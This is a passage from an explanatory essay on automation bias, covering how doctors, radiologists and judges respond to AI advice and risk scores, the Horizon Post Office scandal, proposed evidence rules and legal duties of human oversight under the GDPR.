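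They measured anchoring, the pull of a number on a later estimate, across all 560 assessments. The best-fitting formula gave a weight of 0.55 to the expert's own first estimate and 0.44 to the AI's prediction. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20 per cent and the AI predicts 40. Leaving out the formula's constant term, her new estimate is

0.55 × 20 + 0.44 × 40 = 28.6 per cent.

She has moved less than halfway towards the AI's prediction and by most standards is still judging independently, but her estimate has crossed the threshold. If the AI had predicted 30 per cent, the same weights would have given 24.2 per cent, and nobody would have recorded automation bias. A count of reversals therefore depends partly on where the threshold is, and an institution that looks only for reversals will miss most of the AI's influence.

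On average, the AI's influence made the experts' estimates more accurate. Without a countdown, their estimates were 13.6 percentage points from the correct value when they worked alone and 11.7 points with the AI. Accuracy could improve even though 38 reversals were harmful and only 29 were helpful, because one estimate can get much closer to the correct value without crossing 25 per cent, while another can cross it by moving two points. Some of the 67 reversals may also be ordinary inconsistency, which can't be separated from the AI's effect because no group made the estimates twice without the AI.

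The 7 per cent is a share of all assessments, so comparing it with the mammography figures requires converting them to the same basis. In the mammography experiment, wrong advice came with 30 per cent of the last 40 images. A 60-point drop on those images amounts to 18 per cent of all 40, which is still more than 7 per cent but much less than 60.

Rosbach and colleagues expected hurried experts to show more automation bias. There were 19 harmful reversals with the countdown and 19 without, but the estimates in those cases were further from the truth under time pressure (27.8 points against 19.4), which they interpret as more severe bias. This gap could easily be chance, since there were only 19 cases on each side and the errors varied widely. The evidence that experts relied on the AI more when hurried is firmer, as the weight they gave its prediction rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Relying on it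 more may have been sensible, because their average error with the AI and a countdown was 12.2 points, lower than when they worked alone with no countdown.

More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. Those who had been confident in their unaided estimates also relied on it less, although that effect was small. Higher confidence while using the AI was associated with more reliance, which suggests that a doctor may feel surer because the AI's prediction is close to her estimate, even though the prediction influenced that estimate.

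### When doctors gain little from a better model

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* that giving doctors an excellent model did not make them excellent diagnosticians, which suggests that doctors do not simply adopt what a model tells them. The researchers gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their normal references, and the other half had only the references. The physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps.

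The physicians' median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95 per cent confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, and a physician who copied its best answers would have outscored nearly all her colleagues. In all 22 surviving transcripts, the physicians had used GPT-4.

One explanation is that she would never have seen those answers. The researchers wrote and refined the prompt for the model's solo attempts, whereas the physicians wrote their own, and more than half of them used such tools less than once a month or had tried them once at most. Another is that physicians fixed on their own first idea and dismissed suggestions that contradicted it. Sánchez notes that the trial tested neither explanation. The scoring may also have favoured the model, since it awarded points for each finding listed for or against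 a diagnosis, and fatigue does not limit how many findings a language model lists. The model scored an estimated 16 points higher than the unaided physicians, with a confidence interval from 2 to 30.

The two language-model trials had similar tasks, but one seems to show too much reliance on AI and the other too little. The way physicians received the advice may explain part of the difference. In the trial with planted errors, physicians could consult a finished recommendation, while the American physicians had to get one by conversing with the model. The results are also compatible without that explanation, because a doctor who cannot tell good advice from bad will accept some bad advice and reject some good. Guo and colleagues found this loss of discrimination in other experiments.

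*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a model's suggestions significantly improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and that biased suggestions markedly reduced the gain. Less experienced physicians may therefore benefit most from the advice and also be the least protected when it is wrong.

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured both the benefit and the risk of an AI assistant. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The assistant listened and suggested possible diagnoses, but the doctors could see them in only some of the consultations. Doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 per cent of cases when they could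 see the suggestions, against 62.3 per cent when they could not.

When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8 per cent of the time, compared with 38.8 per cent for doctors who had not seen it. The first figure alone would overstate over-reliance, because a hard case can mislead the doctor and the software in the same way. The assistant's influence accounts for at most the 17-point difference, and the sample was too small to rule out chance (P = 0.09).

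The benefit also calls for some caution because the doctors without the assistant could not look anything up, as they could in ordinary practice. One of the paper's three listed affiliations is also the company that makes the assistant.

### Looking for copying in live clinics

Doctors with real patients might behave differently. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, ran a randomised trial at two hospitals in western China with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists. Before seeing the specialist, two-thirds of the patients talked for about three and a half minutes to PreA, a chatbot that asked about their symptoms and wrote a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. The specialist spent about 15 seconds reading the report before seeing the patient. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used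 PreA on their own, compared with 4.41 minutes for patients who had not used it.

Specialists who received a PreA report had a finished diagnosis, a full waiting room and three minutes per patient, which are nearly ideal conditions for automation bias. The researchers tested whether a classifier could tell these specialists' notes from those of specialists who had not received a report. If doctors were copying the reports, the classifier should have been able to tell them apart, but it did little better than guessing (an F1 score of 0.57, P = 0.81). The researchers also compared history-taking, examination, diagnosis, test ordering and treatment separately and found no significant differences.

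Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt PreA's content. It is good evidence that doctors did not paste in PreA's text on a large scale, but weaker evidence about their judgement. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis of bronchitis from PreA could write the same note as a doctor who correctly diagnoses bronchitis alone. The classifier could not detect such errors because it did not identify the cases in which PreA was wrong or check what the doctors did in them.

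The doctors' notes were also often incomplete. PreA's diagnosis agreed with the doctor's in 66.7 per cent of the cases that the researchers compared. Across the areas they compared, the two disagreed in only 2.8 to 5.7 per cent of cases, and in the rest the doctor had written nothing. When the doctor had recorded a diagnosis, therefore, PreA's agreed with it more than 90 per cent of the time. As with the Spanish police and the VioGén scores, agreement this high could mean that the system was accurate or that its output was accepted without scrutiny.

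The specialists' own answers are inconclusive. Of the 72 who found PreA useful for their decisions, 63 named its diagnostic suggestions among the most valuable features. The suggestions may mostly have confirmed what the specialists would have thought anyway, which would save time but not show in the notes.

### Screening trials and laboratory errors

Breast screening offers a stronger test because missed cancers eventually become apparent. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each examination, or to AI-supported screening. Sánchez summarises its three published analyses.

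In one trial, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading, a ratio of 1.29 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51). Their reading workload fell by 44 per cent. If workload means the number of readings, roughly nine in ten examinations must have had one human reader instead of two, leaving no second reader who might have caught a mistake.

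Radiologists could have detected more cancers overall while still missing others, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The ratio was 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18), which met the trial's standard for being no worse. Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI support and 73.8 per cent without it, and specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups. If radiologists had started overlooking large numbers of cancers that the AI failed to mark, interval cancers should have been more common with AI support. The trial did not assess deaths from breast cancer. It also did not assess overdiagnosis, so some of the extra cancers detected may have been ones that would never have caused harm.

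The results of MASAI and the eye-tracking study can both hold for the same radiologists, even though they seem to conflict. The eye-tracking study measured what happens when the AI misses a cancer, while MASAI measured the overall result across all cancers, most of which a good AI detects.

Suppose an AI misses 10 of every 100 cancers, and readers behave as they did in the eye-tracking study. They would find about seven of those ten without the AI, but only about four with it. To offset the loss of about three detections, the AI would have to raise the readers' detection rate among the other 90 cancers by about 3.6 percentage points. If the AI missed 40 of 100 cancers in a laboratory study, the same readers would lose about 13 detections, and their detection rate among the other 60 would have to rise by more than 21 points to compensate. The readers are equally susceptible in both settings,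 but a researcher would probably recommend the AI in the first and warn against it in the second.

Experimenters use high error rates so that readers meet enough errors to analyse. If the AI were wrong once in 100 images, a reader in the mammography experiment would have met at most one error in an afternoon. Cancer is also rare in screening, at around six cases per 1,000 women, so a reader who expects it in half the images is doing a different task from ordinary screening. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) studied how a test set in which half the examinations contain cancer might bias readers.

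It is hard to say whether readers are more or less susceptible to AI mistakes in real work than in the laboratory. They may check more carefully when a woman's health depends on it. But if Parasuraman and Manzey are right about attention, long runs of correct prompts make people check less, and a reader in her second year with a good AI has seen far more than ten. In that case, she would follow the AI's rare mistakes more often than readers do in the laboratory.

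The trial result is the better guide to whether a hospital should adopt the system, provided that the AI errs about as rarely there as it did in Sweden. The laboratory result shows how much that condition matters, because staff are unlikely to make up for an AI whose performance drops. The first sepsis model, for example, performed worse in Michigan than in its developer's tests. Even when the total improves, some patients are worse off. The three women in the example will never know that their cancers would have been found without the AI.

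Sánchez offers an untested hypothesis for why AI has helped more in screening than in diagnosis from written cases. A mark on a mammogram directs attention to a place that the radiologist can inspect in seconds, while checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This would explain why the mammography experiment came out so badly in a field where AI does well. Its readers received a category, which is closer to a diagnosis than to a mark. Being able to check marks quickly does not help with cancers that the AI leaves unmarked.

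### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

The harm discussed so far lasts only as long as the wrong advice. Bainbridge worried that process operators' own skills would decay, and a 2025 colonoscopy study is the main direct evidence that this may happen to doctors.

During a colonoscopy, software can highlight possible growths on the live video. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). Sánchez cites a randomised trial of 685 patients by Repici and colleagues in which AI raised this rate from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent, mostly through the detection of more small adenomas. Neither that trial nor a second one with a similar result measured whether fewer people got bowel cancer.

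Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it. Nineteen experienced doctors performed 795 of these procedures in the three months before and 648 in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The association remained after adjustment for other factors.

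The design does not rule out other explanations, of which Sánchez lists seasonal variation, trends over time and changes in the mix of patients. The last seems the most serious. Once a centre has AI, some process determines which patients are examined without it. If those patients tend to be at lower risk, the detection rate will fall even if the doctors are as skilled as before. A study that randomly assigned patients to examinations with and without AI after its introduction would address that problem, and a comparison with centres that never introduced AI would account for seasonal variation.

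Even if AI caused the drop, it may reflect a change of habit rather than a loss of skill. Experienced doctors are unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like, but they might have got used to waiting for the software's highlight and searched less actively on days without it. That would resemble the eye-tracking result, and it would probably wear off after a few weeks without AI, whereas a true loss of skill would need retraining. The study did not follow the doctors for long enough to tell which had happened. It also has little bearing on trainees, who might never acquire the skill.

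How much the drop matters depends on how often doctors work without the software. A hospital that always has it running could accept a six-point decline in unaided performance if aided performance is ten points higher than before. But the hospital would have trouble if the software went down, the supplier withdrew it, or an update made it worse, because it would then rely on doctors to notice problems themselves.

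Doctors might not notice a change in their own performance. If the Polish figures are split evenly among the 19 doctors, each found adenomas in about 12 of 42 examinations before AI was introduced and about 8 of 34 afterwards. No doctor could distinguish such a change from chance in their own results, and it became visible only when the researchers pooled the records of four centres.

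## How do courts treat risk scores and machine-generated evidence?

Courts have more trouble checking their decisions than the Polish centres, which could pool their records and see that doctors were finding fewer growths. A judge who jails a defendant never learns what he would have done if released. But courts have a safeguard that hospitals lack, an opposing lawyer with a reason to attack a computer's output. How much that lawyer can do depends on how the output entered the case. It may reach the judge as a risk score, meant as advice on bail or a sentence. A prosecutor may offer it as proof that money went missing. Or a clerk may have used a chatbot to write part of the ruling, in which case neither side knows it is there.

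### Loomis and the written warnings

In 2013, Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, commercial software that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. The scores were high, and the judge mentioned them when he ruled out probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

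Loomis argued that this violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. He objected that the company kept its formula secret, so he could not challenge its scientific validity, and that the software took his gender into account, according to the state Supreme Court's 2016 opinion in *State v. Loomis* (available from FindLaw).

The court ruled against Loomis but limited how judges may use a risk score. They may consider it when setting the conditions of supervision, for example, but they may not use it to decide whether an offender goes to prison or for how long. It also may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community. Loomis's sentence stood because the trial judge had given independent reasons for it (copy of the opinion from California Courts, 2024).

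The court also required every sentencing report with a COMPAS score to warn the judge in writing that the company treats its method as a trade secret, that the score describes a group of similar offenders rather than the individual defendant, and that some studies suggest the software rates minority offenders as riskier than it should. The report must also warn that nobody has validated the software on Wisconsin's population and that its developers did not design it for sentencing. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* also reported the lack of validation.

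The Wisconsin warnings are good, and most of them concern the gaps in validation that the benefits agency's manager left off her slide. But they are the same in every report, so they can't help a judge work out which scores are wrong. A judge who took them seriously could only discount every score by the same amount. Skitka's students made their errors despite a similar general warning, which shows that such a warning can be insufficient. Her experiment had no unwarned group, so it can't show whether the warning reduced errors. To test the Wisconsin warnings, researchers could omit them from a random half of the reports and compare how closely judges' sentences follow the scores in each half. The studies of judges described below varied the score, the recommendation or the explanation, but not the warning.

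The rule that a score must not be decisive is also hard to enforce. If a judge would have given four years without the score but gives six with it, she can cite the seriousness of the crime and the defendant's record in either case, and an appeal court would see reasons independent of the score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote in her concurring opinion in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* that a judge who considers such a tool must put a meaningful process of reasoning on the record. That gives the defence something to challenge, but it does not guarantee that the recorded reasons are the ones that produced the sentence. The German loan consultants, for example, invented explanations for customers.

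### What judges did with the scores

Brandon Garrett and John Monahan argued in *Judging Risk* that people debating the accuracy and bias of risk tools had neglected how judges use them. Several studies have since compared judges' decisions with and without the tools.

Virginia gave risk scores to judges sentencing people for felonies. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response but departed from the recommendations in systematic ways. According to the working-paper version, people with high scores got longer sentences and people with low scores got shorter ones, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. Stevenson and Doleac detected no gain in public safety. Imprisonment did not fall overall either, although the state had explicitly said that the scores were meant to reduce the prison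 population, according to the summary of a talk by Stevenson in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *HDSI’s 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021).

Much of the departure came from Virginia's judges being systematically lenient with young defendants, who reoffend often and therefore score high. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because a 19-year-old burglar seems less to blame than a 45-year-old one. A judge who overrides a score for this reason is pursuing an aim that the score leaves out, not misjudging the risk. The earlier tests of whether a reviewer improves on a model assume that each case has one right answer, so they would count her leniency as an error whenever the defendant reoffended.

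In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending that judges not require money bail from defendants with low or moderate risk scores. In a brief for the American Constitution Society, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) reported that the release rate for these defendants rose from 63 to 67 per cent. This was about a ninth of the 37-point rise that would have occurred if judges had always followed the recommendations.

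The same figures show why agreement is a poor measure of influence. Judges released 67 per cent of the people whom the tool recommended releasing after the reform, and had released 63 per cent of such people before there was any recommendation. An auditor who looked only at the later figure could report that judges followed the tool two times in three. Yet the recommendation raised the release rate for this group by at most four percentage points, and some of that increase may reflect other changes in Kentucky at the time.

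Economist Alex Albright studied why a recommendation would change judges' bail decisions. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* explains that Kentucky had used risk scores since 1976, so the recommendation introduced in 2011 gave judges no new information about the defendant. It only attached advice to scores below a cut-off. Albright compared cases on either side of that cut-off, before and after the change. If judges used the tool only to predict misconduct, their decisions should have stayed the same, but if the advice made mistakes less damaging to them, they should have become more lenient just below the cut-off.

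They did become more lenient there. In Albright's interpretation, a judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime can expect public criticism, and she is better protected if she can point to a recommendation. Canadian judges and lawyers described the same motive in the survey that Jovchevski and colleagues cite. Some judges may instead have read the recommendation as state policy, or welcomed a default in a crowded courtroom. Under any of these explanations, the recommendation influenced judges without making them better informed.

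Interviews support the idea that reputation affects how judges use risk scores. The sociologist Sino Esthappan talked to judges about pretrial hearings, which often last less than five minutes. According to TechYes' *Pretrial risk assessment algorithms research* (2024), some used the scores simply to save time. They often deferred to a score when they thought the charge came from poverty or addiction, because a wrong decision would do little harm to their reputation. Such a judge can defer in one case and decide for herself in the next without changing her opinion of the software.

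### The Dane County trial

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, provides firmer evidence. It tested the Public Safety Assessment, which scores the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. Local rules turn the scores into a recommendation either to release the defendant on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail. Between 2017 and 2019, a court employee numbered cases as they came in, and the judge saw the assessment only in even-numbered cases. In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and defence lawyers sometimes described the defendant's job and family.

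The first analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Kosuke Imai and colleagues, 2020), found that showing judges the assessment had little overall effect on their decisions. The results hinted that it made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores. Such opposite changes would partly cancel out in the average, so a small average effect is weak evidence that judges ignored the score.

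*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), by the same research group, examined whether the decisions had improved. Unnecessary demands for bail are hard to count because nobody can observe what a person who had to post bail would have done if released on a signature alone. Randomisation solves this problem, as some invented figures can show.

| Per 1,000 cases | Judge alone | Judge with score |
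|---|---|---|
| Released on a signature | 700 | 720 |
| Released and caused trouble | 140 | 145 |
| Released and caused no trouble | 560 | 575 |

Cases are assigned to the two groups at random, so both groups should contain about the same number of people who would cause no trouble if released on a signature. Judges with the score released 15 more of these people, so they must have demanded bail unnecessarily from 15 fewer. They also released five more people who caused trouble. Overall they made ten fewer errors, which the researchers can calculate without knowing how anyone who posted bail would have behaved without it. The method assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision, and the total counts both types of error as equally serious.

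In the real trial, seeing the recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of judges' decisions. The recommendations alone generally did worse than the judges, whether or not the judges saw them. The method gives only a range for the accuracy of the recommendations alone, because following them would have meant releasing some people from whom the judges required bail. The Dane County result therefore differs from the average result in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, where the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. If the Dane County judges had deferred more, they would probably have made more mistakes.

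One county's result may not hold in another. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate judges who give more or less weight to the recommendation, and the estimated effect depends on which judges hear the cases. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) points out that local officials choose which recommendation goes with which scores, so the same defendant could get different advice in two places. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) describes how to use the trial's data to design better scoring and recommendation rules, although a better rule would help only if judges responded to it.

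Explaining the score may not change judges' decisions. In the 2022 study, researchers showed eight state judges the assessment with a counterfactual explanation, which describes how the score would change if some fact about the defendant were different. At first the judges thought the hypothetical fact was real. Once they understood, they disregarded it because their job was to decide about the actual defendant, and the explanations did not change their decisions.

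### Judges who ignored the tool

Pennsylvania's judges have had a Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument since 2020, but Dasha Pruss found that they "overwhelmingly ignore" its recommendations. For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), she interviewed 23 judges and other court officials, some of whom called the instrument useless or boring. Pruss argues that distrust does not explain why judges ignore it, although their behavior resembles the algorithm aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found.

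Her explanation is organisational. The state's sentencing commission had weakened the instrument after years of public opposition, so it mostly advised judges to seek more information about a defendant. Counties had different practices for ordering the reports that would contain this information, and judges were poorly informed about the instrument. Judges who had never paid attention to it could not have become averse to it by seeing it make mistakes. Because the study included so few interviews, it is better evidence of why judges ignored the instrument than of how many did.

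Judges' partial and uneven use of risk scores is understandable. They have aims besides preventing crime, they hear from lawyers on both sides, and they don't have to type a justification for a supervisor. They also have reputations to protect, which pushes them towards the score in some cases and away from it in others. Spanish officers and Catalan validators almost never changed a risk level, but their contrast with judges is partly due to measurement. The figures for officers and validators count agreement with the score, while the studies of judges estimate the score's influence, and in Kentucky agreement and influence differed greatly.

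### Horizon and the presumption of reliability

A judge can disregard a risk score, but if a court accepts a computer's record as fact, the defendant has to show why it is wrong. Between 1999 and 2015, the British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters, who ran its branches, after its Horizon accounting system recorded shortfalls in their accounts. Errors in Horizon had caused many of the shortfalls.

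English law had once guarded against this. A 1984 statute required prosecutors who relied on a computer record to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed the requirement in 1999, after the Law Commission advised that it served no useful purpose. The courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine works properly unless there is evidence otherwise. The prosecution still had to prove theft beyond reasonable doubt, but in practice it had to defend Horizon only after the defendant had found a reason to doubt it.

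Subpostmasters could rarely do so, because the Post Office and Fujitsu, which built Horizon, held the error logs. A subpostmaster knew only that the screen showed a loss and that she had not taken the money, and a guilty person would also have denied taking it.

The presumption that a computer system works properly also doesn't establish that a particular shortfall it reports is real. Suppose a system produces 120,000 branch accounts a year and falsely reports a shortfall in one of every 1,000. Most people would say that it works properly, even though it reports 120 false shortfalls a year. If thefts by subpostmasters cause another 60, two-thirds of the shortfalls it reports are errors. A jury deciding whether one of them is real faces the same base-rate problem as the benefits officer with a flagged claim.

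The records then came to support the claim that Horizon was reliable. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* describes how thousands of people lost their livelihoods after repaying losses they could not explain. When a subpostmaster covered a shortfall from her savings, the accounts balanced again and nobody logged a fault. Some subpostmasters pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a theft charge, and every conviction made the next defendant's complaint about the software less believable.

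The High Court found in 2019 that bugs in the Post Office's Horizon software could and did cause shortfalls. After more than 100 successful appeals, Parliament passed a law in 2024 overturning about 900 convictions, according to Flinders in *UK government risks ‘perpetuating’ Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals*.

In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether prosecutors should again have to prove that software works before they can rely on its output. Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (2025) reports the ministry's concern that a broad rule could slow down ordinary prosecutions, because computer evidence includes text messages as well as accounting data. The ministry was also concerned that no rule about reliability would fix a deliberate failure to disclose evidence, which also happened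 in the Post Office cases. The second concern is fair, but a prosecutor who had to prove that Horizon worked would have had to produce some evidence, and the error logs were the obvious evidence to ask for.

The government's latest measures, announced on 21 October 2026, do not change the presumption. They include deadlines for compensation claims, new ways to contest offers and an investigation into software the Post Office used before Horizon. By the end of September, more than 14,000 people had received about £1.73 billion, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

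The history of Capture, one of those earlier systems, is a reason not to expect too much from restoring the old rule. Flinders reports that a court convicted Patricia Owen, a Capture user, of theft in 1998, when prosecutors still had to show that a computer was working properly. Forensic investigators have since found a reasonable likelihood that Capture caused shortfalls. By early 2026 no court had overturned a Capture conviction and Owen's appeal was still pending, so it is not yet clear whether the old rule failed her. But a witness could often satisfy the rule by stating that the computer had seemed to work normally, which could be true even if it had a bug that nobody had noticed.

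### Proposed Rule 707

American federal courts have considered a stricter approach to machine output that resembles expert opinion. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a human expert can testify only if the judge finds that the testimony would help, rests on sufficient facts, and uses reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably to the case. A party could try to avoid this test by submitting a program's output without an expert. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) explains that such output now usually has to be only relevant and authentic. Proposed Rule 707 would hold it to the same standard as expert testimony.

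Under the English presumption, a defendant has to raise a doubt about the computer, whereas under Rule 707 the party relying on the output would have to show that it was reliable. The rule would also require reliable application to the case, which a vendor could not show with an average score from other people's data. For example, a hospital that offers an AI reading of a scan in a malpractice case would have to show that the AI works on scans like the patient's.

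Rule 707 might still not have helped the subpostmasters much. It would apply only to output that would count as expert opinion if a witness gave it, and a court might treat a branch account as an ordinary business record. It also would not apply when an expert testified in support of the output, as a Fujitsu engineer did for Horizon, although the judge would then have to test the engineer's evidence under Rule 702.

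Critics disagree about whether the proposal covers too much or too little. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports objections that it could burden routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage, and that it would do nothing about a deepfake whose maker denies using AI. Experts on complex systems are also expensive, which favours the richer party. The Justice Department opposed the proposal in a 13-page letter, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The article also reports warnings from civil and criminal lawyers that judges are already accepting AI evidence at face value. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested replacing "machine-generated evidence" with "computer-generated conclusions", so that the proposal would cover software that identifies a person in a security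 video but not the video itself.

In June 2026, the committee that oversees federal court rules sent the proposal back for revision and further study, so it is not in force. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since reported that officials are moving towards shelving the judiciary's AI rules project.

### Rulings with invented cases

Neither rule would apply to a chatbot that helps write the judgment. In the summer of 2025, two American federal judges withdrew rulings that contained AI-generated errors.

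Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey refused on 30 June to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* reports that the company's lawyer wrote to him on 22 July, listing quotations in his opinion that did not exist and cases whose outcomes it misstated. Neals withdrew the opinion the next day. By then, shareholders suing another company had already cited it as persuasive authority (Above the Law, *Federal judge pulls opinion with fake quotes*, 2025), having no reason to check whether a federal judge's quotations were real.

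On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law that restricts diversity programmes in public schools and universities. His order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, quoted phrases that are not in the law and cited declarations from four people who may not exist, according to *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026). State lawyers pointed out the errors two days later. The court replaced the order with a corrected version that carried the original date, and refused to restore the first version to the public record.

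After a senator asked about AI, both judges wrote letters that October explaining what had happened. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from public information about the case. Both said the drafts containing the errors went out without the usual review, which in Wingate's chambers includes checking citations with software.

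That is plausible for the first versions, but it cannot easily explain Wingate's corrected order, which still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a case that does not exist. State lawyers had already complained about invented material, so his staff had good reason to look up the remaining citations, and a search for this one would have found nothing. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that a local news site publicly questioned the citation that same month, yet it remained. Perhaps the staff fixed only the errors that the state had listed. That would resemble an omission error, except that the staff would have relied on the state's lawyers, rather than an automated aid, to flag problems.

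On 22 October 2026, a federal appeals court vacated a later order by Wingate that had blocked the law, and reassigned the case to another judge. It did so because of the fabrications and what it saw as misreadings of Supreme Court precedent, and did not decide whether the law was constitutional. Brewer (2026) reports in *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* that one appeals judge had asked during the hearing whether the court could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed the decision.

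An opinion lists reasons without showing which of them mattered, so it is very hard to tell whether invented quotations affected a ruling. Judge Neals issued a corrected opinion in late August and again refused to dismiss the lawsuit, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. The invented quotations may have made no difference to him, or he may have been reluctant to reverse a ruling he had already published.

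The lawyers caught these errors because they knew who their clients were and what the company had said. They would have found it much harder to spot a draft that cited real cases accurately but favoured one side. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran's experiment for *Judge AI* (2025) suggests this could happen. They gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to federal judges. The model followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant seemed, while sympathy had influenced the judges more than precedent had. A judge who starts with a model's draft may therefore start with a different answer from her own. The experiment does not show whether she would keep it, because the model and the judges worked separately. Researchers could test this by giving some judges a model's draft and others only the case file, and planting errors in some of the drafts.

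Neals has since put his ban on AI in writing, and Wingate requires a second, independent review of every draft, with all the cited cases printed and attached, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley releases judges responses owning up to AI use*. Other judges would rather learn to use AI than forbid it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). Wingate's rule should catch a nonexistent case like *Cousins*, because a clerk could not print it. But several of the errors in the CorMedix opinion concerned real cases, and a clerk would find those errors only by reading the printouts.

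## Does a legal duty of human oversight make decisions accountable?

Judge Wingate's rule about printed cases binds only his own chambers. European legislators have written human involvement into general law, so a benefits refusal signed by an officer can fall under different rules from an identical one issued by software. Ruschemeier and Hondrich criticise this division between automated and human decisions. Legal systems rely on the human to make a decision fair and sound, but someone with automation bias may never have engaged with it.

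### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

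European data-protection authorities said in guidance first adopted in 2017 that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The benefits agency's decisions could therefore still count as "solely" automated if an officer just clicked "refuse" on every flagged claim.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that predict whether a person will repay. A woman who had been refused a loan asked how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in outline but withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. Otherwise,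 the woman might have been unable to get an explanation from either company, because the lender did not know how the score had been calculated and SCHUFA had not refused the loan.

The court did not say how strong the influence has to be. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases, but as with the Kentucky bail figures, decisions can match a score much more often than the score changes them. Even so, the judgment focuses on what determined the outcome, which is more useful than asking who signed the refusal letter.

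The benefits agency produces both the score and the refusal, so the question there is whether the officer really took part in the decision. If she signs without reading, the refusal probably counts as automated in law, and the claimant may be entitled to have a person review it. But the agency could pass the request to a colleague who sees the same banner and also has forty files to handle.

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and amended it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The Act sets no minimum standard, such as requiring the reviewer to open the file, and lets ministers specify by regulation what does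 or does not count as meaningful.

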